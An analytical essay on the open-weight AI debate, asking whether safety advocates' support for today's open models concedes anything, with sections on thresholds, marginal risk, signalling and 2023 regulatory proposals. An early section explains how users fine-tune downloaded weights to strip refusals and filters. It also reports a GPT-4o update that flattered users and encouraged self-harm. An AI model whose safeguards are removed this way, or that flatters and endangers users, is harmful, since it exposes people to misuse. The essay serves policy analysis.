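# Is Safety Advocates' Support for Today's Open AI Models a Real Concession?

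## Open-weight models and the support safety advocates offer them

An AI language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of them until the model reliably gives usable answers to questions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, as ChatGPT users do.

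Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have argued over whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models. Safety advocates, the people and organisations that argue for limits on AI to prevent catastrophic harm, usually take the more restrictive side. Many also say they support open release of models that are not yet dangerous. Their critics doubt that this support concedes anything.

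AI models range from fully closed to fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes several stages. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model entirely private. Further along, outsiders can query or customise it through the developer's service. Next come models with downloadable weights, and at the open end, the weights, training data and code are all released with no restrictions on use. "Open source" is a narrower term than "open weights". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Meta's Llama 2 had downloadable weights but a licence that fell short of the usual open-source criteria. The availability of the weights is what matters in this dispute, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and anyone who downloads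 the weights gets the result without paying that cost.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A developer cannot take released weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to switch to it. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not a determined person who already has the file or knows someone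 who does.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it. A closed model's developer can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that people run open-weight models on their own computers, on rented general-purpose servers, or through firms that specialise in hosting models. Only those specialised firms routinely know which model a customer is running. A developer might arrange some monitoring with them, but it cannot monitor a model on someone's own computer.

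Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A user who has the weights can leave the filters out. Removing the refusals takes slightly more work. The user fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on a small set of new examples, until it stops refusing. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that people had altered to strip out safeguards. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, with poor results so far. Casper reports that the best methods applied after the main training run usually hold for a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

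Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, since fine-tuning then has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about how far this approach extends. One attempt at filtering on gpt-oss did not work, and it is unclear what a developer should filter when the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, as in computer security.

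Closed models have weaknesses too. Users trick them into answering forbidden questions, and thieves may one day steal their weights. Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer at Mozilla, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company's power to cut off access affects only its own customers, and that the people safety advocates worry about were never going to be customers. That is a fair point where a comparable open-weight model is already in circulation. It is much weaker for abilities that so far exist only in closed models, which are the cases advocates care about most.

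### The charge that safety rules concentrate power

Supporters of open weights value the same properties that worry safety advocates. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, no company can take it away from a hospital or university that depends on it. A law firm can use the model without outside monitoring and keep its clients' documents on its own computers. People can also retrain the model, which lets them adapt it to a minority language or study it in ways the developer never planned for.

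Some critics also question the motives behind warnings about AI. CSET cites a complaint by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not face open competitors, were telling policymakers that AI is dangerous enough to need government licences. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules so that rivals struggle to comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) attributed the same worry to David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, after the two leading American closed-model companies warned officials about powerful open-weight models. Axios also noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

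The charge can hold without bad faith. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) explains how a rule worded the same for everyone can still burden open developers more. If a law makes developers liable when other people misuse their models, a closed developer can limit that liability by monitoring its users and suspending some of them. An open developer can do neither because it doesn't control the copies of its model, so its safest course is not to release. If enough developers reason this way, everyone else ends up renting capable AI from a handful of firms, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten written from inside the safety movement, grants much of this and describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

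In July 2026 a large group of technology companies signed a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which proposes open weights as a remedy for reliance on a few closed models. It argues that when many organisations can build on advanced models, competition lowers prices and no single supplier can lock customers in. The letter also treats this reliance as a safety problem, because each closed model is a single point of failure whose faults outsiders may not be able to detect. It admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

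Closed companies are not all on the same side, and both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI signed the letter two days after Axios described it as lined up with Anthropic. The signatories also include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the chips or computing capacity that open-weight models run on. Open weights are probably only a partial remedy, too. Kapoor and colleagues expected them to increase competition among businesses that build on models, but thought them unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about four percent of the revenue, which suggests that wide use has not yet spread the revenue very widely.

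Still, prominent safety researchers accept the premise. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, says open weights have a positive political effect because they share power, then warns about what bad actors could do as the models improve. Casper's talk also lists the spread of power and influence among the benefits. So advocates like these need an answer other than denying the benefit.

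### The advocates' reply

Safety advocates usually answer that they oppose open release only above some level of danger. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave an early and careful version of this answer in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They held that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the abilities that would create the most extreme risks. But they argued that some models "likely to emerge in the near future" would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. On this view, a model that is too dangerous to release today could become acceptable once society has better defences.

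Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel build on the same idea in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, proposing conditions that get stricter as models get more capable, up to a level where only verified users could obtain the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiers, with each decision based on demonstrated safety. Companies have adopted similar language. In July 2026, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, writing that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

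This position can be called below-threshold support. Its significance depends heavily on where the threshold lies and who measures it. People in the debate use three different measures, sometimes without saying which.

A **danger threshold** is a level of ability above which an advocate opposes or restricts open release. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* discusses one from Anthropic's safety policy, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not rule this out for one of its models. A threshold can therefore take effect before anyone has shown that a model has the ability, so it matters a good deal who bears the burden of proof.

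Testers of an open-weight model also have to check what it could do after someone has tampered with it. Seger and colleagues warn that a model that behaves safely under closed conditions may not do so after release. OpenAI tested for this with gpt-oss by training copies of the model to behave maliciously, and reported that the copies stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Testing for dangerous abilities is slow and disputed, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Kapoor and colleagues report that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion of the relevant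 operations per second, so training the whole series took less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

This count appeals mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures how much computation goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Better methods yield the same ability from fewer operations, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Meanwhile, ordinary models grow past any fixed threshold. AI Frontiers calls the result a "regulatory cliff" because small models are exempt, while an open developer who crosses the threshold suddenly faces duties it may have no clear way to meet.

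In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues put marginal risk at the centre of the debate. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including web search and closed models. If an open-weight model outputs facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia, the marginal risk from that output is close to zero, however alarming it looks. By contrast, open image models let users with little skill make sexual images of a specific real person without that person's consent, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the added harm considerable.

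Under this method, an analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what the release adds, considers how easily new defences could absorb the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that six omitted part of this analysis. Their own ratings can also become outdated. In February 2024, they rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That rating should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

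Marginal risk also differs between groups. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a group that would find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year. If the model is worth q to that group, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t. With Commey's baseline rates, which are assumptions and not measurements, sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) gain about 39 percent of the model's value after one year, and ordinary defenders (λ = 0.70) gain about 50 percent. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to a substitute, gain nearly all of it. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers and still be worthwhile because it delays opportunistic attackers.

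A danger threshold and a test of marginal risk can give opposite answers about the same model. If an open-weight model that can help with bioweapons is already in circulation, releasing a second that is no better would add very little risk, even though the second model is also above the danger threshold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model which merely copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish what people will later do with it.

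OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it judged the model not substantially more dangerous than others already available, a standard that Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. Each new release is added to the models that the next one is compared with, which makes the next one look harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases in risk can compound. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 5 percent would together raise it by more than 60 percent.

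### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

The gap between open and closed models is now short enough to make this issue urgent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on December 3 using an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. The best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka puts Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier, and the research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January, though companies may have stronger unreleased models. In August, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

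An advocate who supports today's open-weight models may therefore be supporting the last generation below the threshold, or one that has already passed it by someone else's measure. Companies have already released these models, and no one can recall them. If the dispute is about future models, it is unclear what advocates concede by supporting present ones.

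## The case that this support is empty and the case that it is not

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "empty" can mean three things in this dispute. It can mean that the advocate gives up nothing by supporting below-threshold models, that this support is worth nothing to people who want open models, or that the advocate remains free to demand anything next year.

These are separate complaints. Suppose a landlord who expects to demolish a building next spring promises a tenant that the rent will never rise. The landlord expects the promise to cost almost nothing. But a tenant who thinks the city will never permit the demolition has good reason to want the promise, and if it is in the lease, the landlord must keep it even if the city refuses the permit.

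We can test a concession by asking what the giver loses, judged by the giver's own beliefs; what the recipient gains, judged by the recipient's beliefs; and how far the concession limits what the giver may demand later.

### The critics' argument

Critics rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Almost everyone agrees that developers should be free to release harmless models, and that they should not release a model that could help someone kill millions of people.
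2. The disagreement is about models that do not exist yet, and about the rules governments should adopt before they do.
3. Below-threshold support settles neither of those questions, so it costs advocates nothing they were asking for.
4. Supporters of open weights want access to the most capable models. The support leaves those out, so it has little value to them.
5. Advocates, or testers they trust, will judge when a model has become dangerous. They can withdraw the support as soon as it starts to matter, so it puts no constraint on them.

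Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with sympathies on both sides, gave the opening claims some support in July 2024. He wrote that almost everyone wants great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, and that the current fights were mostly about "how many procedural constraints we should lock in now". He attributed this to a breakdown of trust between safety advocates and people who want AI to develop faster. If he was right, the other side could agree with an advocate who says "I support open models until they are dangerous" and still fight about the procedures.

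The complaint about value is older. In 2023, researchers proposed standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that anyone with full access to a powerful model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service. People with full access can retrain the model, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead tends to grow. Permission to download a weaker model does little to stop that. AI Frontiers also calls for openness by default for the most capable models, not only for weaker ones.

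Businesses have a similar worry. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that companies building products on open models count on those models continuing to improve. If the law capped the capabilities of open models tomorrow, these companies would keep the models they have today but lose much of the improvement they were planning on.

The charge that this support does not constrain advocates came up in a forum argument in late 2023. A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, had reviewed the biological-weapons citations in the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues. The resulting post, *Propaganda or Science*, concluded that the evidence amounted to company statements with no public data behind them and one experiment without a control group. A commenter objected that the paper had never called existing models too dangerous. They quoted a footnote in which Seger and colleagues denied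 claiming this, declined to predict how risky the next generation would be, and asked only that developers be willing to hold back a model "if the risks outweigh the benefits".

1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. But 1a3orn replied that the passage, read literally, was "almost tautologically true", since nobody favours releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The paper also recommended specific steps, such as guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be capable of extreme harm. It proposed policies for now, though its factual claims were about some indefinite future.

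This is a good objection to the footnote but a weaker one to below-threshold support in general, because some conditions are more specific than others. An advocate who would hold a model back "if the risks outweigh the benefits" can weigh the risks however they like, so that condition rules out nothing. But if the condition is that tests show the model lets an undergraduate make a chemical weapon, the tests might show no such thing, and the advocate would then have no case under that condition for holding the model back.

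Other comments on the post showed why vague conditions worry people who build open models. One commenter could not tell which future systems safety advocates would ever permit, and thought this uncertainty was a substantial part of the worry. Someone replied that there was enough consensus that nobody knew which future systems would be safe, and that people needed to find out before an irreversible release. That position is reasonable, but it makes refusal the default for as long as the question stays open, even if that takes five years.

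1a3orn had criticised a biosecurity study, and one of the researchers behind it accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, because it had no comparison group using only web search. The researcher still defended the claim about future models. This advocate was honest in not making a claim about current models that the evidence would not support, but that is hard to count as giving something up.

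### The defenders' argument

Defenders can first argue that not everyone agrees about harmless models. Some organisations have wanted limits well below those governments were considering. An advocate who supports today's open models declines to join them, which is a modest concession.

Their better argument is that the support has value because it covers both today's models and every future model that stays below the threshold. Anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated should expect many such models. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, worked out a version of this argument in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), borrowing from how security researchers handle software flaws. They tell the affected parties, allow some time for a repair, and then publish. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it allowed 90 days.

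Under Marks's proposal, testers would first check whether a model could cause new kinds of serious harm. They would be able to retrain it, attach tools to it and combine it with the best closed models, as its eventual users could. They would then disclose their findings, and those able to strengthen defences would do so. If the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, a tool that detected them would have to be widely available. Once the defences were adequate, the developer could release the weights. Marks thought Llama 2 would pass at once because it probably enabled no significant new harm.

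The proposal does not require the two sides to agree about the future. If open-source supporters are right that dangerous abilities are far off, developers test their models and release them. If safety advocates are right that such abilities are close and hard to defend against, the weights stay private. Marks said openly that he expected the procedure might, within a few years, amount to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps".

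One commenter expected the ban to arrive much sooner, even for models far behind the frontier. The commenter argued that no tester could ever declare the list of possible new harms complete because it is endless, that small developers could not afford the tests, and that nobody outside the company would have much reason to strengthen defences or sign the certificate. Marks replied that he meant the rule for large training runs, perhaps those above some compute threshold. That answers the objection about small developers but not the one about the endless list of harms. He had separately suggested fining companies that stalled.

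Commenters on 1a3orn's post had a similar disagreement about insurance. The biosecurity researchers had proposed that anyone releasing weights should be liable for catastrophes and carry insurance against them. One supporter thought this was fair to both sides because insurance would be cheap if the risk turned out to be low. A critic argued that if governments had required the same of open-source software in 1995, 99.9 percent of it would never have been released. The critic considered the proposal "an effective ban" that sounded milder when first proposed.

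Ngo had these procedural disputes in mind. Sincere support for harmless models does not settle them, because an advocate can want weak models to be unrestricted and still propose a test that no developer of such models can afford.

The defenders' remaining claim is that naming a condition for their support constrains advocates, because evidence can then show whether the condition is met. Anthropic, for instance, has said that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk. The strength of this claim depends on how exact the condition is and who does the testing.

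### What the support can cost an advocate

Critics are too quick to assume that the cost is zero. By an advocate's own lights, there are at least four ways to lose.

An advocate who draws the line at mass-casualty weapons still accepts a good deal of fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking from models below it. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral about open weights, admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks sounds callous. How much harm the advocate accepts also depends on where the line falls. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates a high number of deaths from models that cross one bioweapons threshold, so an advocate who draws the line slightly too high could support a release that leads to many deaths.

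Testers also make mistakes. Marks said he only about half endorsed his own proposal, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could anticipate every new harm. They might have no better tools than the public, and the public is much larger. Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Suppose developers release 40 open-weight models a year that testers have judged to be below the threshold, the testers are wrong about 1 in 200, and each mistake causes $5 billion of harm. That makes one mistake every five years on average, and the expected harm is

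40 × 1/200 × $5 billion = $1 billion a year.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They only show that a low error rate can still leave a large expected harm when the mistakes are serious and nobody can recall the model.

Released weights can also become more dangerous over time, as people find better ways to retrain them and build better software around them. Marks added that an open model that is harmless alongside today's best closed model might become dangerous alongside next year's. A commenter on his post thought it not that unlikely that better retraining and software could make even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, good enough to earn a lot of money from online crime. The commenter put the chance of a sudden jump of this kind at perhaps 1 to 5 percent, and suggested that advocates might accept that risk because there were probably larger threats elsewhere.

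The last drawback for advocates is that by helping the use of open models grow, they strengthen people who may well be their political opponents when a model crosses the threshold. Every business, laboratory and hobbyist that comes to depend on open weights has a reason to oppose limits later. Lambert describes an American economy of hosting firms, retraining firms and new products that has grown up around open models, and more than a hundred companies signed the July 2026 letter in favour of them.

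But an advocate also has to consider the political damage this support avoids. Marks thought opposition to open source was already creating a lot of animosity among influential people in the technology industry. Astral Codex Ten expects that a campaign for an early ban would use up all of the safety movement's political capital and fail anyway. For an advocate who agrees, tolerating open models does less damage than opposing them, so calling it a sacrifice would be an exaggeration.

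The invented example can overstate what advocates concede, for two reasons. First, the expected harm is $25 million per release, and an advocate who thinks the average release does more good than that gives up nothing by supporting it. That advocate agrees with the open-source side about those models. Second, advocates cannot stop most releases. If their opposition would have prevented 1 in 10, their support accounts for only $100 million of the $1 billion in yearly harm. An advocate who distrusts the tests, sees modest benefits and has real influence over policy concedes the most, while a writer who likes open models and has no influence concedes almost nothing, even if both use the same words.

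### Why forecasts decide the value

The support's value to the recipient depends mostly on when models will become dangerous, which the two sides disagree about.

Suppose the best open-weight model is always six months behind the best closed one. If closed models cross the danger threshold in one year, the best open model will cross it six months later, so the support covers even the best open model for 18 months. If closed models take ten years, the support covers it for ten and a half years. In general, the support covers the best open model for the time closed models take to cross the threshold, plus the lag.

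If an advocate expects one year and a developer expects ten, the advocate will think the offer gives away 18 months, while the developer should think it is worth ten and a half years. Neither has to be confused or dishonest, and both can be glad of the deal, just as two people who disagree about a horse race can both be glad to bet on it. So even if a critic shows that the advocate expects to give up little, the offer may still be valuable to the developer.

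If critics are right that the danger is remote, safety advocates' support for today's open models covers nearly everything those critics want for a decade, and they ought to accept it. To dismiss it as worthless, they need a reason other than the danger being remote.

Howard's argument is about what happens if AI becomes enormously powerful, since only then would a few companies with full access hold a dangerous amount of power. If AI stays weak for ten years, he gets a decade of open models but had less to fear in the first place. If it becomes powerful soon, the support ends just when he thinks open access matters most. Whichever forecast is right, he has the support only while he needs it least.

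The same offer of support can also concede less over time. In 2024 Ngo said that he would like open models to trail closed ones by a year or two, and that they already did. The lag is now only three or four months. Shortening it from six months to three means open models reach the danger threshold three months sooner, which hardly matters if that was expected to take 126 months but matters quite a lot if it was expected to take 18. For hacking, the shorter forecast now looks closer to the truth. Supporting open models below the threshold probably meant accepting several years of openness in 2023, but may mean accepting only months of it today.

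### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most below-threshold support consists of statements, which are easy to make. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has reduced the discussion of open models to "opportunistic signaling displays". Economists have studied when easily made statements should be believed.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls talk cheap when it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. It can still affect payoffs indirectly, because people act on what they hear. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability. If she also prefers the job that matches her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can learn her ability by asking her.

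They then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so her claim carries no information. The company relies on its prior guess and, given the example's payoffs, gives her the easy job.

Some safety advocates would accept the results of careful tests. Others would like to end open release altogether and find it useful to sound moderate in the meantime. Both would say that they support open models that are not dangerous. An open-weight developer who cannot tell them apart learns little from that statement, and may reasonably keep opposing every rule that either kind proposes.

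According to Farrell and Rabin, cheap talk conveys some information where interests partly overlap, although the message may have to be imprecise. They suggest that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" When Marks wrote that the release of Llama 2 had been good for the world, including for AI safety research, he had little to gain by pretending, because campaigning against a harmless model would have been wasted effort. A promise to accept the test results for some much stronger model in 2029 is harder to believe, because by then the advocate may badly want to break it.

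Costly signals can help with this second kind of statement. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands as ways for governments to convince each other that they are serious. Leaders sink costs by spending up front, such as by mobilising troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their promise, typically because voters at home will punish a retreat.

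Sunk costs belong with the cost test. Advocates sink costs by spending money on open models now or giving up some of their reputation for them, for example by paying for a small developer's safety tests or publicly defending an unpopular release against other advocates. The expected $1 billion a year in the invented example may weigh heavily on an advocate who cares about the victims, but it is a weaker signal because outsiders cannot see it and the advocate does not personally pay it.

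Tying one's hands counts toward the constraint test. For example, an advocate who names a measurable ability, a test and an outside tester in advance will look dishonest if they demand a ban after a model passes. If-then commitments, which promise a stated precaution if a model turns out to have a stated ability, are meant to create this kind of constraint. An advocate can give up nothing when they make the commitment, so a concession can do well on the constraint test even when it seems to involve no sacrifice.

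### Who sets the threshold

Critics answer the argument from forecasts by pointing out that the developer's ten and a half years depend on the threshold staying where it is. If advocates also choose the threshold, they can lower it.

Suppose a developer who distrusts the offer sees a 30 percent chance each year, spread evenly over the year, that advocates will get the threshold lowered far enough to cover the best open model. That figure is invented, but a sceptical developer would not find it extreme. A developer who was counting on 126 months can now expect about 33. On the one-year forecast, the expected period falls only from 18 months to about 14. Distrust therefore reduces the offer's value most for the people who had the most to gain from it.

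The support can also shrink without anyone lowering the threshold. Lambert expects that once a government has the right to review models above some level, it will raise that level much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby better. As ordinary open models improved, they would then enter the restricted range under the same rule. The burden of proof can have a similar effect. Under the tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, a model's release is delayed if nobody has shown that it is safe.

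In a second exchange under 1a3orn's post, one commenter thought the biosecurity evidence, despite its flaws, was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests. By "temporary," the commenter meant that the rules might have a time limit or a scheduled review. A critic of restrictions replied that much of the worry would go away if the limits had a real chance of loosening once tests found models of a given size to be safe. But the critic doubted they would loosen, because regulators avoid risk and many advocates wanted compute thresholds to come down over time. The critic would have been less worried if the safety movement could credibly promise to push for limits that rose by default. The first commenter then admitted to expecting the rules to become permanent, since better tests would probably confirm the danger.

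The critic had asked for something specific but got a forecast. A scheduled review is still worth having if the reviewers might find the models safe, and someone who expects the tests to confirm a danger can agree to be bound by the results. But no one advocate can make that promise for the whole movement, which includes organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI and was named by the critic among those wanting much lower limits.

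So the reply about who chooses the threshold seriously weakens loosely worded support, but it does less harm to support that states its own limits, as Marks's and Ngo's proposals show. Marks would give the developer no deadline for release. If society needed ten years to defend itself against some ability, the weights would stay private for ten years, and he left open which body would certify the defences. Ngo took the idea from Marks but wanted a fixed waiting period before release, to apply if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. He feared that bureaucracy and special interests would stall an open-ended process.

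An advocate gives up more by accepting a fixed period, because it runs out whether or not the defences are ready. A fixed period is also more useful to a developer, who can plan around a date. To stop a release, the advocate would have to argue openly for changing the rule, whereas under Marks's version a release would be blocked if nobody signed the certificate.

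## From limits that existing models broke to acceptance of those models, 2023 to 2024

How much an advocate concedes by supporting today's open models depends on what that advocate wanted before. Someone who asked in 2023 for limits that would have covered those models has conceded something by accepting them, but an advocate who never wanted such limits has conceded nothing, even if both now use the same words.

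Users of open models who worried that safety groups wanted to take those models away often heard that this was a myth, and that the groups only wanted to stop a tiny handful of future models. In January 2024, 1a3orn, the critic of the biosecurity citations, called that reply false and published a list of organisations and people as evidence. According to 1a3orn, many of them had advocated rules that would have made it a crime to release models already in circulation, and even more had pushed for rules that would have held open models at about their level at the time. Most of the list concerns Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

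### What the 2023 proposals asked for

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for its one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, made its proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy. In 2023, the agency asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. In the Center's reply, as 1a3orn quotes it, a "powerful AI system" was one that reached any of several limits, including 10^23 FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters (the individual weights) and more than 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

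None of these directly measures danger, but regulators had little else to use. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a reply to the same request, noted that there was no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced AI systems, and recommended developing evaluations and audits.

"Ban" is 1a3orn's word for the requirements that the Center for AI Safety wanted powerful systems to meet. 1a3orn judged that these would effectively stop anyone from releasing the weights, but didn't explain which requirement would do so. The Center also wrote that its rules would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". That could be true even if 1a3orn was right, because few organisations train models of this size but thousands of people retrain them and build on them.

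The inference is easier to follow for The Future Society, a think tank that wanted to influence the EU's AI Act during its negotiation. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed sorting general-purpose models into tiers with different duties. According to 1a3orn, the middle tier ran from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, or from 68 to 88 percent on MMLU, and its developers had to be able to withdraw models they had already deployed. Developers can't withdraw weights that other people have downloaded, so if 1a3orn describes the duty correctly, it would have ruled out open release for models in that tier, whether or not the think tank called it a ban.

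PauseAI proposed the lowest limit. It wants a treaty setting up an international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, to approve new training runs "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion. Because the rule covers training, it would apply to closed developers as well. The agency would also have to approve deployments, and a developer of open models could in principle get both approvals. Whether the proposal amounts to a ban depends on how often the agency would refuse.

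SaferAI, a French safety organisation, is on the list because its chief executive said open source was fine "up to somewhere around Llama-1". Advocates today express similar support for open models below a threshold, but this threshold was lower than the best open model people could already download.

1a3orn also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research and explicitly called for government action to prevent the release of Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million.

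Other people who wanted regulation in 2023 wanted it for later models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* recommended keeping external audits and licences for the most powerful systems, "especially ones that are yet to be developed". Seger and colleagues had not called existing models too dangerous, and Marks would have allowed Llama 2. None of these advocates had proposed a limit on Llama 2 that they could later withdraw.

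### How Llama 2 compares with the limits

Anyone can estimate a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text its developer used. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go into processing the token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the total is about

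6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is more than eight times the Center for AI Safety's compute limit. The model stayed within the Center's other two limits, with 70 billion parameters against a limit of 80 billion and an MMLU score of 68.9 percent against a limit of 70. But exceeding one limit was enough. People had also already retrained Llama 2 into versions that scored above 70 percent. The original model exceeded the limits in The Future Society's tiers for both compute and test score, the latter by less than one point.

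1a3orn's claim that the compute limit would have banned Llama 2 is slightly too broad. Training the version with 7 billion parameters took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. Hobbyists with a single graphics card were probably running that version, and they could have kept getting models like it.

The same rule of thumb gives the following estimates for other models of the period. All are open-weight except GPT-3.

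| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8 |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38 |
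| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 |

A limit of 10^23 FLOP was therefore below what OpenAI had used three years earlier. The models covered by support for "today's open models" also changed quickly. The largest open model in July 2024 had taken about 45 times as much compute to train as the largest Llama 2 model a year before.

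### The Center for AI Policy's revisions

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that started in 2023 and had no connection with the Center for AI Safety, publicly revised its limits. Its first proposal would have required a federal licence for "frontier" AI. A model could fall into this category in several ways, including by scoring 70 percent on MMLU or by being trained on more than a trillion tokens. All the Llama 2 models and most open language models then in use had been trained on more than that.

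The group had said that its rules would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics on the forum where it announced itself doubted this. One counted more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face with "Llama-2" in their names and expected each to need government review. Another estimated that 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year were about language models.

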